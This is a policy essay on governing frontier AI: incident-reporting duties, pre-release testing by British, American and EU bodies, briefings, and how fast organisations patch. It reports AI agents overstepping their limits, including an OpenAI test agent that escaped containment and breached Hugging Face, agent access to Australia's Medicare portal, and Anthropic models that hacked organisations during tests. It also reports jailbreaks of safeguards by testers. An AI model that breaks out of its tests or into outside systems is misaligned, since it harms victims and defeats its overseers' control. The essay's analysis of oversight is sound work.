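Companies also say that they need time to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company's announcement because it was still investigating. This argument has some merit, since early accounts can need correcting. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face added to its first notice on 27 July and later corrected the length of the attack, the description of the data and the role of third parties.

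But that incomplete first notice was useful. Hugging Face published it without knowing who the attacker was, and Reuters' sources say OpenAI realised only after it was published that its own agent was responsible. An unfinished investigation is a good reason to delay a full explanation, but not to delay telling a victim or its government that something has happened.

### What a duty to report would change

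The case for a legal duty to report is that when a model breaks into a system and the owner doesn't notice, the developer may be the only one who can find out, and it has several reasons to keep quiet. The people harmed by its silence, such as patients whose records a model may have seen, have no say in the decision.

If a law had required developers to notify the affected government within 72 hours of discovering a break-in, the deadline Congress chose for critical infrastructure, Australia would have heard about the Medicare access 47 to 77 days after it happened instead of 84. Most of the delay would have remained because OpenAI took so long to discover the access.

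In the Hugging Face case, a deadline that started on 20 July would have changed little, since officials seem to have known within three days. A duty that also covered control incidents without an outside victim could have helped more. If the deadline had started when OpenAI's staff found the compromised internal system on 5 July, officials would have heard by 8 July, three days before the breach began. If it had started when a team saw agents on the internet on 26 May, officials would have had more than six weeks' warning before the breach. They might not have acted on it, but they could at least have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem before it resumed testing.

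AI agents often try things that their operators didn't intend. Under a broad duty to report incidents, a developer afraid of penalties might report every blocked attempt, and CISA, already short of staff, would struggle to pick out the serious cases.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could require developers to report any entry into an outside system and any case where an agent got past the controls meant to contain it, but leave the reporting of failed attempts voluntary. The first notice could be a few lines long, and developers could correct it later. Congress could also bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the notice itself as evidence, which would give developers less reason to stay silent for fear of liability. Victims could still sue over the break-in.

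A reporting deadline that starts at discovery favours developers that don't look hard for incidents, so a reporting duty would work better alongside a duty to monitor tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July.

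## Consultation outside the United States

The Australian government had no say in how OpenAI tested its models before one of them got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. Most governments are in a similar position. Their hospitals, banks and ministries run much the same software as American ones, so a model that can find flaws in it threatens them too. But most frontier developers are in the United States and answer first to the US government. Britain has responded by asking developers for early access to their models, and the European Union has passed a law. Many other countries depend on what their allies tell them.

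### How Britain gets early access

No British law requires a developer to show UK AISI a model. The institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025). The institute had tested more than 30 models by then.

The UK government doesn't routinely disclose which models its AI Security Institute tests before release. Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release. When later asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, the minister declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders therefore usually learn about a test only if the institute or the developer publishes something about it.

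Developers have reasons to agree to testing. They get expert testing from a team that includes former OpenAI and Google staff (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026), and the institute can't block a release. The government says the findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*), though it is assessing its own institute.

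According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, UK AISI was the only non-American body given access to Mythos Preview to assess its safety. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also been one of a few organisations to receive Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. She said the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's counterpart to CISA, to advise companies and regulators on their defences (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Foreign governments want early access largely so that they can warn their own hospitals and banks without waiting for the US government to do so.

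But the institute has little power over what happens after it tests a model. In the same debate, a peer said that the institute's testers had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay such launches. The minister confirmed the testing but did not respond to the claim about the weaknesses, and said existing regulators were best placed to manage the risks in their own sectors. Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses before launch or considered them minor.

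### The request to hold models back

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' claim that this was the first major model a developer had withheld from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

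On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. None of these accounts gives the date of the request, so it is unclear whether it explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

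The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That claim is hard to check. UK AISI had tested several American models before release, including GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, so the claim can be true only if American officials finished their own review first each time or did not enforce the policy.

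Each new organisation with access to a model is another place from which someone could steal it, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to find flaws in American networks. This risk is a stronger reason to restrict a wide release to foreign partners than to restrict access for a small government laboratory that had already handled Mythos Preview. British testers don't endanger an American hospital by measuring what a model can do, and if they find a flaw in software that both countries use, the patch protects both.

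Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, offers another explanation. He argues that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. American officials who see it that way might regard British testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

The British government avoided criticising Washington in public. It said that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Earlier in September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The institute doesn't need every model to follow the trend, but it can't be sure of getting the ones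 that matter most if the developer or the White House decides which ones to share.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Narayan had privately lobbied for a change and that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan said in a speech that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models "before they are released". He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

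Narayan's promise, as quoted, would hold even if American officials still tested each model first, though news reports took it to mean that British testers no longer had to wait for the Americans. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation of models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

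He also set up a task force to protect British government systems. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in those systems. Such work can use models already on sale, so another disagreement with Washington is less likely to disrupt it.

### What a second tester adds

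Testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they make more attempts. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts on average, adding a second team's ten attempts to the first team's ten would cut the chance of seeing no success from about 35% to 12%. But CAISI could get the same result by running all twenty attempts itself, at little extra cost.

The stronger reason for a second team is that it may use different methods. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness in a model's safeguards. If their methods are unrelated, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If both use the same prompts and tools, that chance could stay at 60%. British and American testers have worked together for years and probably miss some of the same weaknesses, so the actual chance would fall between these two figures.

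UK AISI also has more capacity than CAISI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed this out when he called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". CEPA notes that governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments, and UK AISI's published results give them another source of evidence.

Other countries may benefit more directly, since AISI lists informing policymakers in allied governments as part of its work. It deepened its partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June. When a developer withholds a model from the UK, Australian and German officials may therefore lose a source of information too.

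A second government tester also has drawbacks. More people handle an unreleased model, the developer's engineers have to support two sets of evaluations, and the two teams may disagree just before a launch. These are good reasons to limit the number of government testers, but Britain has a strong case for being one of them.

### What waiting for American review costs

Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 October and plans to launch it on 5 November. If American and British officials start their reviews at the same time, both have 35 days. If the Americans go first and take 30 days, the longest period allowed under the June executive order, the British get the model on 31 October and have five days. If the American review takes 13 days, as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted, the British have 22 days.

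Five days may be enough for a preliminary assessment like the one of Kimi K3, but probably not to fix what the testers find. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier about three weeks after first launching it. If British testers found a similar jailbreak on 3 November, the developer would have to delay the launch or release the model with a known weakness.

The wait also gives British organisations less warning. A hospital in Leeds, for example, can't prepare during the weeks when only American officials know what a model can do.

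The two governments could avoid most of this by testing at the same time. If American officials worry that British findings might expose flaws in American systems, they could ask UK AISI to share the findings privately and delay publication until the maintainers have patched the flaws. This would give American officials time to secure their systems without reducing the time British testers have.

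Some critics think Britain should stop relying on voluntary testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could require a test before a developer sells a model in Britain, but such a law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. An American export control could also forbid a developer to hand over a model for testing, even if British law required it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the June order against Anthropic may be an early sign of governments treating AI development as a security matter.

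According to the University of Oxford, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raises the broader question of whether Britain has "reliable, sovereign access" to the most advanced AI. A British frontier model would give UK AISI something to test without the US government's permission, but testing it would not reveal what American models could do to British systems.

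### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers of the most capable models. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must then test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks it could pose across the EU. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

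These duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused to. Under the Act and the code, the European Commission receives most of its information about a model around the time of launch or later.

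| Step | When it happens |
|---|---|
| The developer tells the Commission that a model has passed, or will pass, the computing threshold | Within two weeks of knowing, which can be well before release |
| A developer that follows the code sends a report on the model's risks and test results | By the time it puts the model on the EU market, with a short extension possible |
| The Commission demands documents or information to check compliance | Mainly after the model is on the market |
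| The Commission evaluates the model itself or through independent experts | Mainly after the model is on the market |
| The Commission requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | After the model is on the market |

The early notice is useful for planning, but it concerns computing power and doesn't show whether a model can break into a network. The risk report should cover that, but it may arrive on launch day, too late for European banks to prepare before the release. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is one reason it may not cover OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face breach.

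In late August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers to send developers requests for information about their security practices. Unlike the questions that the US National Cyber Director's office emailed to developers in the spring, these requests are binding. Under the EU AI Act, each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

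The Commission's requests may also help with unreleased models. A company's rules for isolating its tests and guarding its models usually also apply to its next model, so officials can find a weak practice before it causes another incident. But a developer can answer every question without letting the Commission run an unreleased model, so the Commission would still have to rely on the company's account of how it protects its models and what the next one can do.

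A government's power to fine a developer or order a recall after release can give the developer more reason to test carefully and fix problems before launch. This works less well for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall.

The EU's law works only if the developer wants to sell the model in Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks with the company and about three months after the model's release. It did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which was already out. Britain had tested Mythos 5 before its release, despite having no legal powers over Anthropic. So far, a trusted testing team seems to have helped governments get access to unreleased models more than a strong law has, but the law gives the EU more ways to respond once a model is on its market.

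### Models for European defenders

OpenAI also supplies its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, to ENISA, and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. That is enough for 3,000 full-length runs of The Last Ones.

This access has helped defenders. ENISA used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have patches. Poland's cyber response team found six in the operating system of MikroTik, which makes network equipment. The team confirmed that MikroTik's patches stopped attacks it had already observed. In a November report, ENISA and its sister team CERT-EU described a review of 27 software projects with several developers' models. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the reported issues and confirmed 95% of them. This rate doesn't show how serious the flaws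 were or how many reports were still waiting for an answer.

None of this is consultation before a release. OpenAI says the access is for authorised security work, such as reviewing software and testing fixes, and does not mention giving the agencies a model before launch or asking their advice about a release. Some agencies may have received models that the public couldn't use, since OpenAI gives its most capable cyber models only to selected customers. Even then, they would have received them after OpenAI had decided who could have access.

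These agencies can still learn a lot about what a model does on real systems. If OpenAI asked them about the next model before launch, they could give much better advice than officials who had only heard a briefing.

### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* on 23 June that they called for a response from whole organisations and society as a whole. The warning was advice to the public and did not give anyone access to an unreleased model, though some of the agencies behind it, such as the NSA, may have drawn on what they learned from early access.

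A joint warning can reach organisations that would never get a briefing from a developer, and it carries more weight than a company's statement about its own product. But the timing was awkward, because eleven days before Fadilpašić's report, the Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals, including those of the other four countries, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Defenders in those countries were told to prepare for more dangerous models while the US government was denying them access to two of the most capable ones.

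### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and talks it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

The incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick message could explain what had happened and help the victim shut the agent out. But the channel would be used only after something had gone wrong, and neither country is reported to have offered the other a look at its unreleased models.

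For Chinese models such as Kimi K3, American and British officials have had to rely on testing after release, when any attacker could already use them.

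## What briefings can and cannot achieve, compared with testing

American and British officials tested Kimi K3 after its release, and there is no sign that its developer, Moonshot, briefed them beforehand. With American developers, officials can often get briefings and also test the models. A briefing is faster and can reach people who run the threatened systems, while a test produces evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's claims. Several American politicians and both leading developers now want Congress to make testing compulsory, but the Trump administration mostly does not.

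### What a briefing can do

In a briefing, a developer can warn officials within hours, before anyone outside the company has tested the model. Even a warning that turns out to be exaggerated is useful, because many of the first precautions, such as checking that backups work and taking old machines off the internet, are cheap and sensible anyway. Officials can then pass the warning on to many more people. In April, two British ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, warned businesses in an open letter about the growing cyber risks from AI models, according to a post on longform.social.

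Briefings also introduce people who will need each other in an emergency. In July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A list of contacts would have let Hugging Face ask each large developer that day to check its own tests, though it would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several major banks met the National Cyber Director at the White House in April. Testers have no particular reason to bring such a group together, since they only need to work with the developer.

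Officials can use the same meeting to explain their priorities. They may know which utilities have no security staff or what foreign hackers have been looking for, which can help a developer decide which software to scan first or whom to include in a limited release. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company would "take some guidance from the White House". Since the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, however, a developer may interpret a suggestion as an instruction.

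Finally, a briefing can get defensive work started, as Bessent and Powell tried to do with the bank chiefs in April. An executive who has heard the warning from a senior official can't later claim not to have known. But warnings lose their effect if officials issue them about every new model. A demonstration may be more persuasive than a briefing. Gold reports that OpenAI held a workshop in Washington where staff from the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies tried its latest model themselves. A workshop probably doesn't allow enough repeated attempts to measure anything, though.

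### What a briefing cannot do

Officials can't check a developer's claims by asking it more questions, because every answer comes from the same company. Lying to federal officials is a crime, which should deter outright falsehoods, but a company can still show its best demonstrations and leave out the failed attempts. Officials may therefore struggle to tell from a briefing whether a developer has a dangerous model or just wants attention.

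Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model can take over a well-defended network. Assume the company would claim this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. After hearing the claim, officials should raise their estimate only to 39%. Now suppose testers would report success 80% of the time if the model had the ability and 10% of the time if it didn't. A reported success should raise the officials' estimate from 30% to 77%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a claim is weak evidence when the company would probably have made it even if it were false.

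A developer also can't tell officials about something it hasn't noticed. Anthropic did not discover that its models had hacked three organisations until it reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If officials had asked about such break-ins before the review, the company could have honestly given a wrong answer. Outside testers use different tasks and methods, so they might find an ability that the developer missed.

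A briefing also does not bind anyone. In *AI #173*, the blogger thezvi recounts that officials called Dario Amodei in June about the Fable 5 jailbreak, that he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and that the export controls followed anyway. Promises made in a briefing are not binding either, and Amodei argues that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

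Some developers will never attend a briefing. A foreign company may have no reason to come, officials may not have heard of a small developer, and a criminal group that has modified an open-weight model will stay away. Even if every large American developer were completely candid, officials would still learn about only some of the models that attackers can use.

Testers can do more once a model is public, though by then it is too late to affect the release. According to MeriTalk, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran covert tests on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026, and they did not need the companies' permission.

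### Briefings, voluntary tests and compulsory tests

No US federal law requires testing yet, so the last column of the table describes how a requirement would probably work under proposals such as Amodei's. It doesn't describe the European Union's law, under which developers do most of the testing themselves.

| | Briefing | Voluntary testing | Legally required testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information received | The developer's description, selected results and forecasts | Scores and records from the testers' own runs | The same, plus any documents that the law makes the developer hand over |
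| Who checks it | Nobody, unless officials follow up | A government or independent tester | A government agency or a licensed tester |
| Time needed | Hours | Days to weeks | Probably weeks, perhaps with a legal time limit |
| Legal force | None | None; the developer can decline | The developer must submit the model, and officials may be able to block it |
| Public record | Little beyond leaks and company statements | Varies; UK AISI publishes many results and CAISI few | Depends on the law |
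| Usual failure | Officials believe or dismiss a claim without being able to check it | The developer withholds the model or hands it over late | The test goes out of date, or models wait in a queue |

A legal duty to allow testing would stop developers from refusing, but it wouldn't make the tests any better. CAISI has a small budget and changing leadership, and it would have to do more work with the same staff unless Congress also gave it more money.

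California has started by establishing who can do the testing. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), one new state law, SB 813, provides for criteria to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks. It doesn't oblige developers to hire one. Another, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. This is slow, but a duty to test would achieve little without competent testers.

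### Where testing fails

In GAO's covert tests, investigators got past the safeguards of all four products and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They used a scenario about an explosives attack for two of the products and one about an attack on the electricity grid for the other two. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between products. A member of Congress can conclude that determined people could get past these safeguards in the spring, but can't tell which company's were weakest or whether they have improved since.

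A model can also be too capable for a test to measure precisely. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, according to thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because the model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. For an 80% success rate, the estimate fell below four hours. Officials who hear only "16 hours" could easily think the model is more reliable than it is.

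Testers may also ask the wrong question. The Last Ones measures whether a model can attack a network when told to. A perfect score would not show whether the model might break into another company to get the answers.

Compulsory testing before release could lead customers to take a pass as proof that a model is safe, and it would give developers more reason to train their models for that particular test. Testers would then need to keep changing the tasks, which would make it harder to compare one year's models with the next year's.

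### Why a test result still needs a briefing

Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model completes the cyberattack test The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The manager of a small water company can't do much with that number until someone explains that the model started with access to the network and moved from machine to machine using stolen login details. The manager can then ask the company's IT supplier to divide the network and replace any shared passwords. The developer instead needs to know which safeguards the testers got past and how.

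Vulnerability reports on their own "do not protect anyone", according to an OpenAI statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), which describes an ENISA report, also finds that the slow steps come after a flaw is discovered. A more precise test score wouldn't speed up those steps.

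Briefings are probably useful both before and after a test. Beforehand, the developer can tell testers which abilities worried its own staff, so that they don't spend a short testing period rediscovering them. Afterwards, the testers can explain the results to the people who have to act on them. The testers should lead the second briefing, because a developer could easily present the results in the most flattering way.

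### How much patching fits into a warning

The Vance–Bessent call came about a week before the launch of Mythos Preview, and the June executive order allows up to 30 days of government access. Defenders have longer than either period before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which UK AISI estimated in July takes four to seven months.

For that estimate, AISI compared two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it was nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who already have a capable closed model.

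These periods seem short compared with the time organisations take to patch. The credit rating agency Moody's reported on 19 October that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

The 87-day median gives a rough idea of how much patching each warning allows. If organisations fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, they will have fixed a share of 1 − 2^(−*t*/87) after *t* days. The second column of results assumes that the software's maintainer needs 30 days to write the patch, because a warning about a new model often concerns flaws that have no patch yet.

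| Length of warning | Share fixed if a patch already exists | Share fixed if the patch takes 30 days to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 0% |
| 30 days | 21% | 0% |
| 4 months | 62% | 52% |
| 7 months | 82% | 77% |

The real pace varies because IT staff tend to fix the most urgent flaws quickly and leave others open for years. The table therefore probably understates how much gets fixed in the first week and overstates how much gets fixed by the seventh month. Moody's also used data from February 2026, and organisations may have become faster or slower since then.

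Other estimates of patching time vary widely. Verizon found a shorter median of 43 days in the year to October 2025, up from 32 the year before. But organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list of those under attack, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, so the median probably leaves out many flaws that nobody finished fixing. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 900 organisations, sponsored by a security company, 74% said they fixed serious flaws within one to seven days (SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*). If that were typical, a week's warning would be enough for most organisations once a patch existed. Moody's figure is a better basis for planning because it uses data from the security firm Bitsight rather than organisations' accounts of their own performance.

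The same amount of advance warning also helps some organisations more than others. The security company Detectify found that its customers in finance fixed 30.6% of serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 8.3% for those in the public sector (Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026)). Many organisations depend on an outside IT provider, and 45% of the providers in ENISA's survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

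Attackers are much faster. The security company Rapid7 found that they started exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure, and within a week in 71% of the cases it tracked, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). These figures cover only flaws that attackers chose to exploit, but a defender can't know in advance which those will be.

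A week is therefore much more useful for reducing exposure than for patching. In its advice on collective cyber defence, OpenAI recommends other protective controls where a patch would disrupt an essential service. A hospital, for example, could block outside connections to a vulnerable machine or limit who can log in to it. Thirty days adds time for testing and planning, but only the lag of several months is long enough for most of the patching.

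Officials would be safer planning for four months than for seven, however. The lag starts when the closed model is released, so each month of delay before patching leaves one month less to patch. Someone who gets past the closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one. AISI adds that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later results suggest that matching it may take longer for some skills, since Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

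### Objections to briefings

One objection is that briefings are publicity. In May 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). The Blaze's opinion piece *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) cites the example of OpenAI in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam, and the model now looks primitive.

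The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested for itself. A warning can help a company's sales and still be true. Current attacks do give the sceptics some support. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described attackers using AI in their operations, and a Rapid7 vice president said that the boom in finding flaws had not led to a boom in exploiting them. The warnings may have been exaggerated or early, or limited releases may have worked. Officials could reduce the publicity value of a briefing by asking companies not to mention it in their announcements until an outside tester had checked the main claims.

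**Briefings favour large companies.** The companies invited learn officials' concerns before their smaller competitors do, and they can influence the rules that follow. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes a related complaint about Amodei's proposals. He argues that if rules apply only to frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers.

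Only a few companies make frontier models, so it is hard to see whom else officials could ask about them. A testing threshold based on what a model can do also spares most start-ups. But testing would be harder on a newcomer that reached the frontier than on OpenAI, because a month without sales matters more to a company with one product. The objection that consultation favors established companies is a good reason to put a time limit on tests and to publish the advice officials give at private meetings, but a weaker reason to stop holding the meetings.

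**Private briefings let officials respond to each new model without making rules for the next one.** After the June order against Anthropic, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute criticised AI policy decisions that a few people make behind closed doors on the basis of non-public reports. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes him in *What Washington must do* and adds that the order looked arbitrary.

In April officials had good reason to rely on briefings rather than wait for a law. They could call a developer the same day, while Congress would have needed months to pass a law, and they could use the briefings to learn what a sensible law should cover. This reasoning has since become less convincing. By December officials had been consulting developers for eight months, and the main result was a voluntary process with unpublished terms. Because the terms are unpublished, it is also hard for Congress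 to learn from the process and write something better.

### Who wants compulsory testing

The Trump administration prefers to let companies regulate themselves. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Trump has claimed that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. He also warns that strict rules would help China catch up. That concern is real, since a 30-day wait for testing before every American release would use up between 14% and 25% of the lead over open-weight models that AISI measured. But a developer could keep working on its next model during the test, so it would lose more in sales than in technical progress.

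David Sacks objects that compulsory testing could create a queue. In August he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. A queue is likely if Congress requires tests without funding testers. A law could avoid some of the delay by letting a company release its model if the testers missed their deadline, but an overworked agency would then let models through unexamined.

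Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI companies wanted the government to give them a "liability shield", meaning protection from legal responsibility for harm, and that it would refuse. He held OpenAI's managers responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said the companies "can slow down any time they want to". If the government tested and approved a model, the developer could later tell a court that officials had found it safe, and the victims of an attack might get no compensation.

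Liability gives developers a reason to be careful and doesn't require officials to understand the technology, but it works less well for cyberattacks than for most accidents. A hospital that is attacked may never learn which model the criminal used, a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and courts act only after the harm. Testing and liability can be combined, and under Amodei's proposal a company would remain liable even if it had followed all the new rules. A court might still treat a passed test as evidence of reasonable care, so the proposal doesn't fully resolve Bessent's worry.

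OpenAI has supported compulsory testing since June, when it proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend improvements, without giving it the power to approve or block a release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought this reasonable because a civilian agency that works mostly in the open is less likely to turn testing into licensing (thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

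On 9 September, OpenAI said that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*). It asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The word "gates" implies that a model could be kept from release, which would go beyond the June plan.

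OpenAI's proposals of 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, concentrate on cybersecurity. OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. It also proposes a legal duty for developers, model hosts and users to secure the systems they control, which would cover OpenAI's own internal tests. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can strengthen their systems before advanced attack abilities become widely available.

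In his essay of 30 November, Amodei goes further and calls for mandatory tests run by government agencies or outside organisations that they license. He would also place evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees. Developers would also have to assess the risks of training and using a model internally. Officials could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could impose stricter ones.

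The rules on internal use would cover models that a company never plans to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The power to block is riskier. Le Pogam complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic's experience in June makes that concern reasonable, and a right of appeal would partly address it.

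Both companies stand to benefit from the rules they propose. On the day Amodei's essay came out, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. A law that also slowed its competitors would make such delays less of a disadvantage. But the argument for the law doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, because a company that wants to be careful will find it easier if its rivals have to be careful too.

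Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked for the GAO's covert tests. She is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress and has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to critical infrastructure. On 18 November she said Congress must "quickly take up and pass legislation". In that statement she did not specify whether a law should require testing before release or what should happen if a model does badly. Some Republicans, including the two who signed the June letter about export controls, have also pressed the administration for clearer rules. Even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, a testing law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
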